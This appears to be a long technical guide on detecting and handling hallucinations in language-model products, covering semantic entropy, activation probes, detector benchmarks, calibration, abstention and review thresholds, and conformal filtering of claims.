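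Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and simple math word problems. Six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families each answered 400 test questions per dataset in one sentence, without access to any documents. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 79.0%, compared with 69.8% for P(True), 69.1% for entropy without grouping, and 68.7% for a classifier trained on the models' activations. The discrete version of semantic entropy did about as well as the full one. These models are old, but semantic entropy's AUROC stayed between 78% and 81% across model families and sizes.

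The grouping step can also go wrong. Llama 2 was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. Both are right, but the software put them in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain. Ten answers split evenly this way have an entropy of 0.69 nats. A team should therefore decide how precise an answer its users need and put that in the instructions for comparing answers.

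Longer texts need extra steps, because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-documented people and split the text into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's score was the average semantic entropy across its questions. This method beat both P(True) and asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true, but it takes several requests for every claim.

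### Ten identical wrong answers

If the museum opened in 1925 but all ten answers give 1924, the semantic entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, the same as for ten right answers. Farquhar acknowledged this when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the research: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They call an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They then built two test sets for each model, one with only self-consistent errors and one with only inconsistent errors. Each set had the same number of wrong answers and was paired with the same number of right ones. The table gives the range of AUROC over four open models and two datasets, one of trivia and one of science questions:

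| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 65–86% | 46–63% |
| P(True) | 67–85% | 53–75% |
| Semantic entropy | 82–92% | 36–54% |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 86–96% | 75–86% |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 86–92% | 69–79% |

Semantic entropy is often worse than chance at detecting self-consistent errors because these errors have an entropy of 0. No right answer can have a lower entropy, so a wrong answer can at best tie with a right one, and AUROC can't rise above 50%. The few results slightly above 50% may have come from fresh samples that did not agree perfectly. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, perform best on these errors but still lose accuracy.

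Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, and so made up a growing share of the total. A team that upgrades to a stronger model may therefore find that its agreement check catches a smaller share of errors, even though the product makes fewer of them.

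Tan and colleagues don't establish why models repeat these errors, though they suggest misconceptions in the training data as one possibility. The errors do tend to differ between models. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to repeat the same error. The researchers used this by passing the answer through a second model and training another probe on that model's activations. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes:

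score = (1 − λ) × first probe + λ × second probe

With λ chosen on separate data, the AUROC of the same-dataset probe on self-consistent errors rose to between 81% and 93%.

### Errors that are consistent, confident or both

Agreement and token probability can point in different directions. Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, combines them into four types of error, whose initials give the scheme its name:

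| | Answers vary | Answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | *Drift*: agreement checks and judge models can detect it | *Entrenched*: only a judge model with independent training can detect it |
| Low token probability | *Confabulation*: all three can detect it | *Knotted*: token probabilities and judge models can detect it |

A team can use this table to choose a second detector. If most of the errors an agreement check misses are knotted, token probabilities will catch some of them. If most are entrenched, neither more samples nor token probabilities will help.

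Part of the scheme is true by definition, because the same agreement and probability scores are used both to sort the errors and to detect them. Chauhan therefore checked it against labels from outside the scheme, using Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On 115 questions about rarely viewed Wikipedia subjects, 38% to 50% of answers fell into the confabulation cell, more than into any other. But about 30% of GPT-4o's and Gemini's answers fell into the entrenched cell. Chauhan explains that when a question follows a fixed pattern, such as "What is X's occupation?", the model may repeat a common answer like "politician". These shares include both right and wrong answers, so they only roughly indicate the mix of errors.

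The worst results came from 500 questions that have no answer. The three models confidently invented answers to 88% to 93% of them. Chauhan tested 15 scores on GPT-4o, covering agreement, token probability and judge models, and 13 did worse than chance. P(True)'s AUROC fell from 67.5% on trivia to 33.1% on these questions, so it usually gave inventions higher confidence than proper refusals. Only about 47 of GPT-4o's 500 responses counted as correct, so the exact figures are uncertain. Combining the scores did not help either. Chauhan recommends identifying such questions before the model answers, then either refusing them or running a search. For the benefits assistant, a rule that catches questions about future rates would help more than sampling an invented figure ten times.

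### Probes

A probe looks for a pattern in the network's activations that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. To build one, a team collects answers from the model, labels them right or wrong, and records the activations that produced them, often those at the last token. It then fits weights w and a constant b so that:

P(correct) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of recorded numbers, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. When the product runs, the probe needs only one answer and adds very little computation.

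Srey and colleagues tested which of the many proposed refinements to probes matter. They compared 19 kinds of input on seven datasets and five open models with 4 billion to 12 billion parameters. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, it was hard to beat simple inputs such as raw activations or attention patterns, which record how much the model draws on each earlier token. Larger classifiers improved results with weak inputs but added little with strong ones. Most of the benefit came from the first 128 to 256 labelled answers, which one expert could label in a few days.

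The training data mattered more than the classifier. Labels from a judge model produced better probes than labels based on word overlap with the reference answer. Asking for one sentence of explanation before the answer usually made errors harder to detect, and asking for long reasoning only partly restored the probe's accuracy. Srey and colleagues recommend training on direct answers, although the effect varied with the model and the task.

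Probes lose accuracy when the questions change. In Srey and colleagues' tests, AUROC fell when a probe was tested on another dataset of the same task type, and fell further on another type of task, such as when going from short answers to multiple choice. Raw activations lost much of their lead over more compact inputs, such as the ten highest token probabilities at each step or a measure of how much the activations differ between layers. A team that chooses a probe by its score on familiar questions may therefore pick one that works badly on new ones.

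In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on about 7,000 short benchmark answers and applied them to single claims from long texts about people, books, cities, inventions and other subjects. The best probes were roughly as good as semantic entropy with five samples, although they needed only one. They were among the strongest methods on Qwen, but on Gemma and Llama, methods that need no training were often as good or better. In some domains the probes performed close to chance. A ready-made probe can therefore serve as a first detector for a new product, but the product team has to test it in each domain.

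A probe also doesn't reliably solve the problem of unanswerable questions. Chauhan trained one on trivia questions, using the last layer of Llama 3 8B. Its AUROC was 72% on trivia and 44% on the unanswerable set. A probe on an earlier layer reached 63%, so the activations contain some useful information, but not much that a simple probe could use.

### Flagging invented names as the model writes

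Most of these methods score a finished answer. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) describes probes trained to score each token as the model writes. The probes detect invented names, dates, citations and similar details, which have clear boundaries in the text. For example, only the final "02" in "born in 2002" may be wrong, so training rewards the probe for giving a high score to at least one token in an invented detail.

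Claude Sonnet 4 produced the labels by searching the web for the details in long answers and marking each as supported or not. A person checked a sample of 50 labels and agreed with 84% of them. In a test with planted errors, the procedure found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe had an AUROC of 87%, compared with 71% for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. A second version of the probe, which also slightly adjusts the model's weights, reached 90%. With the threshold set to flag 10% of genuine details, this version found 72% of the invented ones. If 10 of the 100 details in a report were invented, it would flag about 7 of them, along with 9 genuine ones. Adjusting the weights can change what the model writes, so the training includes a penalty that keeps the output close to the original.

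These probes carried over to new subjects better than those in Srey and colleagues' study. They did about as well on medical questions that were not in their training data, and they also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems. This may be partly because the training data included long, varied texts. When Obeso and colleagues trained probes only on short trivia answers, AUROC on long text was about 10 points lower.

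The software can also stop an answer as soon as a token passes the threshold and reply "I don't know" instead. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B normally attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping risky answers raised the share of attempted answers that were right, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes are not yet reliable enough for real products. The probes also don't directly target errors in which every name is real but the relationship is false, such as crediting a real scientist with someone else's discovery.

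### What commercial interfaces still provide

Users of closed models can't access activations, and token probabilities have become hard to get. According to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, the company's reasoning models have not returned them since o1-preview. Some later models return them when the developer turns reasoning off, but not always. A developer reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that the probabilities disappear when the output must follow a fixed format, and *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* describes a request that worked on GPT-5.4 but not on GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.6 still lists an option to turn reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra has no such option, according to EvoLink, which resells access to models.

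Google's newer models show the same trend. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no token probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. These are individual developers' reports, and providers change their interfaces often, so a team should test the exact model and settings it plans to use.

The model's written reasoning may be hidden as well. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) say that Claude Haiku 5.5 omits it unless the developer asks for a summary. The model can also reject a request that sets the temperature. The team can still sample repeatedly at the default setting, but it can't adjust how much the answers vary. It should first confirm that they vary at all, since a product that reuses stored replies would return the same answer each time a question is repeated.

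With text alone, the options are:

| Signal | Available with text only? |
|---|---|
| Token probability | No |
| Stated confidence | Yes |
| P(True) | Only as a verdict, or as the share of "true" verdicts over several requests |
| SelfCheckGPT | Yes |
| Semantic entropy | Yes, in the discrete version |
| Probe | Only on an open model that reads the finished answer |

The last option works surprisingly well. When Obeso and colleagues used a probe on one model to check text written by another, the probe's AUROC was typically within 2 to 4 points of its AUROC on the first model's own text. Larger models were better checkers. A team using this method has to run the open model itself, but doesn't need access to the internals of the model that wrote the answer.

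Sampling is simpler to set up but can be expensive with a reasoning model. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens. If an answer and its reasoning take 2,000 tokens, ten extra samples cost $0.80, or $80,000 a month at 100,000 answers a month. Most teams would have to reserve sampling for the kinds of question that proved risky in their edge-case tests.

For those questions, it may be worth sending some requests to a model from another company. The small overlap between Qwen's and Llama's errors suggests that when the first model repeats an error, a second will often give a different answer. Tan and colleagues tested this idea using activations rather than written answers, so a team would have to measure how many errors comparing written answers catches.

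## Choosing a detector and deciding when to answer, abstain or send to review

A detector only produces a score. The team still has to choose a detector that works on its own task, convert the score into a probability that the answer is right, and decide what the product does with a doubtful answer. Published comparisons are a rough guide to choosing, because the best detector changes with the task and the model. The later steps are mostly arithmetic, but the team has to decide how bad a wrong answer would be.

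### No detector wins on every task

In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. The answers came from four open models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, and every detector scored the same answers. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer by comparing it with reference answers. These are AUROCs in per cent for six of the detectors on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Detector | Question answering | Answers from retrieved documents | Summaries | Maths | Code | Tool calls |
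|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 68 | 61 | 56 | 66 | 59 | 54 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment version) | 74 | 71 | 64 | 81 | 55 | 66 |
| Semantic entropy | 62 | 51 | 52 | 51 | 67 | 60 |
| Average token probability | 76 | 71 | 64 | 78 | 64 | 83 |
| Model grades its own answer | 72 | 73 | 64 | 80 | 69 | 63 |
| SAPLMA, a probe | 81 | 78 | 67 | 83 | 71 | 93 |

SAPLMA reaches 93% on tool calls but only 67% on summaries, where none of the 16 detectors exceeded 68%. A team that read only the tool-call result would badly overestimate how well the probe checks summaries.

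The probe had an advantage in the table's comparison because Li and colleagues trained it on labelled answers from the same dataset as the test. Probes lose accuracy when the questions change. In other tests, comparing repeated answers worked best for Llama 3.1 8B on multilingual reading questions (74%), and having the model grade its own answer worked best for Qwen3 8B on maths (77%).

Detectors with more access to the model weren't always better. On Llama 3.2 3B, detectors that read activations averaged 65.9%, slightly less than the 66.5% for those that use token probabilities. Stated confidence averaged 58% on that model, while three methods that compare repeated answers averaged 68% to 69%.

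The methods also differ greatly in speed. On one graphics processor, scoring 100 answers took 4.5 seconds with token probabilities and 444 seconds with semantic entropy, which needs five extra answers to each question. A team should therefore try token probabilities first if its provider returns them, and generate repeated answers only where they catch more errors.

### Why semantic entropy did badly

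Semantic entropy averaged between 58% and 62% on the four models, far below the 79% that Farquhar and colleagues reported. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. Semantic entropy scored 71% to 79% on TriviaQA, whose short factual answers resemble those in the original tests, but only 50% to 55% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, which is close to chance.

An entailment classifier may put two correct solutions to a maths problem in different groups because their steps and wording differ, even though they reach the same number. A team could avoid this by extracting the final answer before grouping. Li and colleagues also took five samples instead of ten and used a different entailment classifier, and either change may have lowered the scores.

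In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) offers another explanation for very small models. In tests on models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, wrong answers tended to agree because the models repeated common misconceptions, while right answers came in more varied forms. Semantic entropy therefore gave right answers higher risk scores than wrong ones, as did two of the other five methods, a judge model and a check against retrieved evidence.

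A team can reverse such a score only if it has labelled answers that reveal the problem. Li and colleagues used the test data to choose the direction of each score, so no AUROC in their tables can fall below 50%. Their results may therefore be better than those a product would get by using a detector as documented.

### Results from small models may not carry over

The ranking of detectors can change with the size of the model. Li and colleagues ran seven of their datasets on both Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.3 70B. Averaged over those seven, the score for stated confidence rises from 61% on the smaller model to 71% on the larger one. The entailment version of SelfCheckGPT falls from 67% to 64%, and a method that counts words shared between repeated answers falls from 72% to 64%. Stated confidence therefore moves from worst of the three to best.

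This is a reason to doubt that any of these rankings hold for the leading models of late 2026, which are far more capable than Llama 3.3 70B and often reason at length before answering. The benchmark also includes no closed models, and some of its results are imprecise. For example, the HumanEval coding test contains only 33 answers from Llama 3.2 3B, and the 95% interval for the AUROC of token probabilities there is 30% to 77%.

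The comparison is still useful for drawing up a shortlist. A team with text access might test stated confidence, an agreement check and a judge model on the same labelled answers from each domain. It should compare their recall at a false-alarm rate its reviewers can handle, because two detectors with the same AUROC can have different recall at that rate.

### Combining detectors

If each detector misses different errors, combining them should help. *BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) combined 31 signals from answers by Mistral 7B, including semantic entropy, token probabilities, and whether the answer changed when the model reasoned first or when the question was reworded. A classifier trained on labelled answers turned these signals into one score and had an AUROC of 81% across seven datasets, compared with 60% for semantic entropy alone.

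Within single datasets, however, the combined detector's AUROC ranged from 54% on yes-or-no questions to 75% on questions about common misconceptions, always below the pooled figure. Each of the seven single-dataset classifiers had less training data than the pooled one, which may explain some of the gap, but the mix of datasets probably explains more. Error rates ranged from 27% in the easiest dataset to 85% in the hardest. A detector that used only the question's source dataset would have a pooled AUROC of roughly 78%, based on the sizes and error rates that Bera and colleagues list, even though it could not separate right answers from wrong ones within any dataset.

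The classifier didn't receive the dataset's name, and the researchers rescaled the signals within each dataset, which removes some clues to the dataset's identity. But yes-or-no answers could still leave a recognisable pattern in the signals. The same problem can arise in a product with several domains, so a team should compute AUROC within each domain and disregard the pooled figure.

Bera and colleagues also found that most of the signals added little. A version with four signals and five requests per question scored 78%, against 79% in the same test for the full set of 31 signals and 30 requests. This one-point gap means little, because the labels came from an automatic comparison of each answer with the reference, which can misjudge small factual differences.

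Some combinations of detectors add almost nothing. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that, among answers to which the model had given a probability of at least 95%, agreement between repeated answers had an AUROC of 54% for Mistral 7B and 52% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. A team that already filters on token probability would therefore pay for extra samples and catch few of the remaining errors. The best signal in that test, the spread of probabilities in the network's final layer, reached 69% and 73%. Before adding a second detector, the team should test it on the errors the first one missed.

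### What a flag means when errors are rare

Suppose a product gives 10,000 answers, of which 4% are wrong, and its detector has 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. The detector flags 320 of the 400 wrong answers and 960 of the 9,600 right ones, or 1,280 in total. Only 25% of the flagged answers are wrong. Of the 8,720 answers it doesn't flag, 80 (0.9%) are wrong.

The calculation is shorter in odds:

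odds that a flagged answer is wrong = odds that any answer is wrong × recall / false-alarm rate

The odds that any answer is wrong are 4 to 96, or 1 to 24. The detector multiplies them by 0.80/0.10 = 8, which gives 1 to 3. The same detector gives very different results in the three domains of the employee assistant, which start from different error rates:

| Domain | Wrong before filtering | Flagged | Wrong among flagged | Wrong among the rest |
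|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook questions | 2% | 11.4% | 14% | 0.5% |
| Benefits questions | 4% | 12.8% | 25% | 0.9% |
| Employment law | 20% | 24.0% | 67% | 5.3% |

An employment-law answer that passes the detector is still more likely to be wrong than an unchecked answer about benefits. Labeling answers that pass as "verified" would therefore mislead users most in employment law, where errors do the most harm.

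This detector is also better than most real ones. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, its 80% recall and 10% false-alarm rate correspond to an AUROC of about 93%, which SAPLMA reached only on tool calls. Under the same assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 75% would have a recall of about 37% at that false-alarm rate. It would flag about 1,110 of the 10,000 answers, of which 13% would be wrong. The remaining answers would still have an error rate of 2.8%, compared with 4% for all 10,000.

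### Turning a score into a probability

Deciding what to do with a single answer requires knowing the probability that it is right, which raw scores rarely provide. For example, a model may state 90% confidence in a set of answers when only two thirds of them are right. Calibration uses labelled answers to adjust raw scores so that they match how often answers with those scores are right.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used a standard method with just two adjustable numbers. They asked Qwen3-14B whether its own answer was true and expressed the result as log odds, z. They then fitted α and β to 500 labelled answers:

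probability of being right = σ(αz + β)

As before, σ turns any number into a probability. A raw score of 90% has odds of 9 to 1, so z = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. If fitting to the labels gives α = 0.5 and β = −0.4, the calibrated probability is σ(0.7), or about 67%. With a positive α, the formula keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change and calibration can't fix a detector's bad ranking.

Good calibration doesn't imply good ranking either. A detector that gave every benefits answer a 4% risk could be perfectly calibrated on average but would be useless for choosing between answers. In Cherif's tests, semantic entropy (after the reversal) had the best calibration, with an average gap of 8 points between predicted and observed error rates, but its AUROC was only 53%. The model's rating of its own answer had the best AUROC, 69%, but an average gap of 39 points. A team could use the model's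 self-rating after calibrating it, but calibration wouldn't fix semantic entropy's poor ranking.

Each domain needs its own calibration because error rates differ. Suppose a detector separates right from wrong answers equally well in two domains, and a certain score means 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1, for benefits questions, where 4% of answers are wrong. In employment law, 20% are wrong. Before seeing the score, the odds that an answer is right are 24 to 1 for benefits and 4 to 1 for employment law, six times lower. The same score in employment law therefore means odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60% confidence.

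Cherif tested whether thresholds transfer between datasets on which small models got 2.5%, 74% and 93% of answers wrong. A threshold tuned on the 93% set had an average F1 of 85% there and 6% on the 2.5% set. Even the 85% is below the 96% that flagging every answer would have scored.

To calibrate for a domain, a team can fit α and β on half of its labelled random sample and check them on the other half. For the check, it sorts the answers in the second half into bands by predicted confidence, then compares each band's predicted confidence with the share of its answers that are right. A sample with only 12 errors is enough to fit two parameters at most, and the estimates will be imprecise.

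### How many questions to answer

A curve of error rate against *coverage*, the share of questions that the product answers, shows what each threshold would achieve. The team sorts its labelled answers from most to least confident, moves down the list and computes the error rate so far. Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong:

| Coverage | Wrong answers so far | Error rate so far | Error rate in the last fifth added |
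|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 2% | 2% |
| 40% | 8 | 2% | 2% |
| 60% | 15 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 80% | 40 | 5% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 100 | 10% | 30% |

A manager who allows an average error rate of 5% might choose 80% coverage. But 12.5% of the last 200 answers admitted at that level are wrong, and the safer answers ranked above them bring the average down. If a user should never see an answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong, the product should stop at around 60% coverage.

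The curve is flat at its left end. Lowering coverage from 40% to 20% loses 200 answers without reducing the error rate, because the detector gives the remaining mistakes high confidence scores. No threshold on this detector will bring the error rate down to 1%, so a product that needs that rate will need a better detector, a source to check against or a human reviewer. The error rate is also least certain at this end of the curve, where four errors in 200 answers give a 95% Wilson interval of 0.8% to 5.0%.

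A better detector lowers the error rate whatever share of questions the model answers. Terven and colleagues first filtered Qwen3-14B's answers to TriviaQA questions using the model's calibrated ratings of its own answers. Over two confidence thresholds, 65% and 85%, this filter let through answers to 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. They then trained a separate selector on 8,000 labelled answers to predict which ones were right. It let through answers to 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. Some of the answers marked wrong were probably right, since the grading required an exact match with a listed answer.

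The selector did much worse on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google. The researchers kept the calibration from TriviaQA, and the selector scored lower than if it had abstained on every question, because the scoring penalised wrong answers. A product that keeps its old settings for a new kind of question risks the same result.

### When an answer is worth the risk

The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Kalai and colleagues' penalty rule makes this explicit. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected score for answering is:

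p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The product should therefore answer only if its confidence exceeds t:

| Confidence needed, t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Right answers needed to offset one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 3 | 3 |
| 90% | 9 | 9 |
| 95% | 19 | 19 |

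The last column is the easiest way to choose t. If a team thinks one wrong answer about benefits does as much harm as nine right ones do good, the product should answer only at 90% confidence or higher. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces this kind of rule to Chow's 1970 work.

The rule works only with calibrated confidence. Suppose a product answers whenever its model's reported confidence is 95%, but only 80% of those answers are right. With t at 90%, each answer has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so abstaining on all of them would score better.

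### Why the threshold belongs in software

Putting the rule in the prompt may not make a model abstain often enough. Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four had negative scores, which is worse than abstaining on every question. Newer models may do better.

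Moon tested 12 versions of four smaller open models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, the threshold had little effect, and raising it from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

The models' poor knowledge of their own reliability doesn't fully explain this. In another test, Moon told the models the threshold and the probability that an answer was correct, then asked whether to give the answer. Their choices still hardly depended on the threshold. A team that adds "answer only if you are 90% sure" to a prompt and sees more abstentions should therefore rerun the same questions with 50% instead. If the abstentions stay the same, the number has no effect.

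Training a model to follow the threshold has had mixed results. Terven and colleagues tried four versions of reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good decisions, and found no consistent gain. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) also reports that it is hard to make one model follow whatever threshold a user names.

Ordinary software can compare a calibrated score with t, and raising t will then never increase the number of questions answered. How well this works still depends on the calibration. In Moon's tests, an external threshold did better than the "I abstain" line at 50% when it was calibrated on the same questions. It did worse than that line at 75% when it was calibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects.

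### When a review pays for itself

If a person can check an answer before the user sees it, the team can compare costs in money. Let a review cost r and an error cost E, and suppose for now that the reviewer catches every error. Without a review, the expected loss is (1 − p)E. The review is worthwhile when that exceeds r:

(1 − p)E > r, or p < 1 − r/E

If a review costs $2 and an error costs $50, the team should review every answer with confidence below 1 − 2/50 = 96%. If an error costs $5, the threshold is 1 − 2/5 = 60%.

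In the earlier example, reviewing all 1,280 flagged answers costs $2,560 and prevents 320 errors. Preventing those errors saves $16,000 if each costs $50, but only $1,600 if each costs $5. At $5 an error, the team should review only the flagged answers with at least a 40% chance of being wrong. For employment law, at $50 an error, even the answers that the detector passes have an average risk of 5.3%, above the 4% limit. A person should check every answer in that domain unless the team can use the calibrated scores to find a safer group among those that passed.

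Reviewers miss some errors. If they catch a share c of all errors, the limit becomes 1 − r/(cE). When c is 70%, the limit falls from 96% to about 94% for the $50 error and from 60% to 43% for the $5 error. Less effective review is worth paying for less often, but the unreviewed answers then need some other protection.

Abstaining has a cost too, because a user who gets no answer may phone the help desk or give up. If every review cost the same, the team would send all doubtful answers to whichever was cheaper, review or abstention. In practice, a wrong answer takes a reviewer longer because someone has to write the right one. Suppose a review costs $2 plus $12 if the answer needs replacing, an abstention costs $8, and an error costs $50. The expected costs are:

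- Answer: 50(1 − p)
- Review: 2 + 12(1 − p)
- Abstain: 8

The cheapest policy is to answer when confidence is above about 95%, send the answer to review when it is between 50% and 95%, and abstain when it is below 50%. These prices are invented, but a team can usually estimate its own well enough to tell whether the upper limit should be nearer 60% or 95%.

When there are more doubtful answers than reviewers can handle, they should start with those that have the highest expected loss, which is the probability of an error multiplied by its cost. If an answer has 90% confidence and an error would cost $50, the expected loss is $5. If another has 50% confidence and an error would cost $5, the expected loss is $2.50, so it can wait even though it is much more likely to be wrong.

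### Removing claims until a target is met

Long answers offer another possibility, which is to remove the doubtful claims and show the rest. Conformal methods set the threshold for removal from labelled answers in a way that gives a statistical guarantee. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes the version that Mohri and Hashimoto introduced in 2024:

1. Collect n labelled answers and give each claim a confidence score.
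2. For each answer, find the lowest threshold at which every claim that remains is true.
3. Sort these n thresholds from lowest to highest.
4. For a target of 90%, use the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
5. In new answers, remove every claim that scores below it.

Suppose an answer has a true claim at 95%, a false one at 80% and a true one at 70%. Its threshold is just above 80%, which removes both the false claim and the true one at 70%. With 99 labelled answers, the team would use the 90th threshold in the sorted list. If that is 82%, the product removes every claim below 82%.

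The method guarantees that a new answer has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims. This holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but poor scores make the method delete many true claims to reach the target. Even an empty answer counts as a success, because it contains nothing false. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) warns that a valid rule may keep too few claims to be useful. A team should therefore report the share of true claims the method keeps along with the guarantee.

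The guarantee is also an average over all traffic. Suppose the employee assistant meets its 90% target with these results:

| Domain | Share of traffic | Answers with no false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Handbook questions | 80% | 93% |
| Benefits questions | 15% | 88% |
| Employment law | 5% | 48% |
| All traffic | 100% | 90% |

The guarantee holds even though more than half of the employment-law answers contain a false claim. Ye, Pan and Li (2026) point out in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* that a single threshold can be too lenient for hard prompts and too strict for easy ones. The remedy is to set a separate threshold for each domain, using that domain's own labelled answers. A 90% target needs at least 9 labelled answers and a 99% target at least 99, but with so few, the method must use the highest threshold in the sample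 and may delete nearly everything. A few hundred would give a more useful result.

The guarantee holds only if new answers come from the same mix as the labelled ones. A new model, a revised handbook or a sudden run of questions about redundancy changes that mix. The guarantee also doesn't account for errors that the labellers missed.

Conformal methods can also decide whether to show a whole answer. Terven and colleagues note that the guarantee limits the chance that a question leads to a wrong answer being shown, which differs from the error rate among the answers shown. If the limit is 5% of all questions and the product answers only 20% of them, a quarter of its answers could be wrong without breaking the limit.

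### What to do with a doubtful answer

A product has more choices than answering or staying silent:

| Response | Suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | High calibrated confidence | Users can't tell which answers are the remaining errors |
| Answer with a warning | Cheap errors that the user can check | Most warnings are false when errors are rare |
| Show the source | A short passage that settles the question | The source may be outdated, and users may not read it |
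| Ask a question | A missing fact that the user knows | Adds a step and can't supply knowledge the model lacks |
| Abstain | No usable source, and no reviewer in time | Withholds right answers too |
| Pass to a person | Costly errors and an expert who can reply in time | Expense and delay |

The choice should depend on why the answer is in doubt as much as on the score. If an employee asks about a notice period that depends on length of service, the assistant should ask when the person started. Ten sampled answers might disagree only because they assume different start dates, and a reviewer couldn't settle it either. If two editions of the handbook conflict, the assistant can use the current one and link to it. If someone asks about next year's benefit rates, it should say that the company hasn't announced them. A question about the deadline for a legal claim should go to a person, because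 a missed deadline may be impossible to fix.

Warnings are easy to add, but they don't make a costly error acceptable. Suppose an answer has 90% confidence and an error would cost $50. If a warning leads half of the users to check the answer and avoid the harm, the expected loss falls from $5 to $2.50, which is still more than the $2 cost of a review. In the example with 4% errors, three out of four warnings would appear on correct answers, so users may learn to ignore them. With a specific warning, such as "The handbook doesn't mention part-time staff", the reader at least knows what to check. A general notice under every answer that AI can make mistakes doesn't help the reader tell a good answer from a bad one.

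Showing the source can expose errors even when the detector reports high confidence. It works best when the product displays the supporting sentence next to the claim, with the document's date. With only a link to a 90-page PDF, users have to find that sentence themselves. If the support check found no such sentence, the product should show that, because a loosely related link makes an unsupported answer look better supported than it is.

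When the product abstains, it should tell the user what it looked for and where to go next. The employee assistant might say, "I couldn't find a rule on this in the current handbook. The HR team can confirm it." The team should also label a random sample of the answers the product withheld. If 90% of the withheld handbook answers turn out to be right, and a mistake would only have wasted a few minutes of an employee's time, the threshold for that domain is too strict.

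## Which domains can be trusted: law, medicine, public information, software and mathematics

A calibrated score helps determine how a product should handle one answer, but a team choosing what to build, or a reader deciding which answers to rely on, has to judge a whole kind of task in advance. "Law" and "medicine" are too broad for that. Confirming that a court case exists takes seconds, while confirming that a contract review missed nothing may take a lawyer a day. Five questions about the task give a better first estimate of how far to trust the output than its subject does.

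### Five questions about a task

1. *Is the fact widely documented?* Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, but they tend to guess about real things that few people have written about.
2. *Does it change?* A model may remember last year's rule, and a web search may return a page that still gives it.
3. *Does it vary by place or person?* An answer can be right for England and wrong for Scotland, or right for full-time staff and wrong for part-time staff.
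4. *Can someone check the answer cheaply and surely?* Adding up a column of figures is cheap and settles the matter. A second medical opinion costs more and may only produce a disagreement.
5. *What does an undetected error cost?* A wrong release date for a film costs almost nothing, but a wrong registration deadline can cost someone their vote.

Documentation, change and variation affect how often the model is wrong, and checking affects how many of its errors reach the user. Together with the cost, they give a rough measure of risk:

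expected harm = chance of an error × chance that the checks miss it × cost of the error

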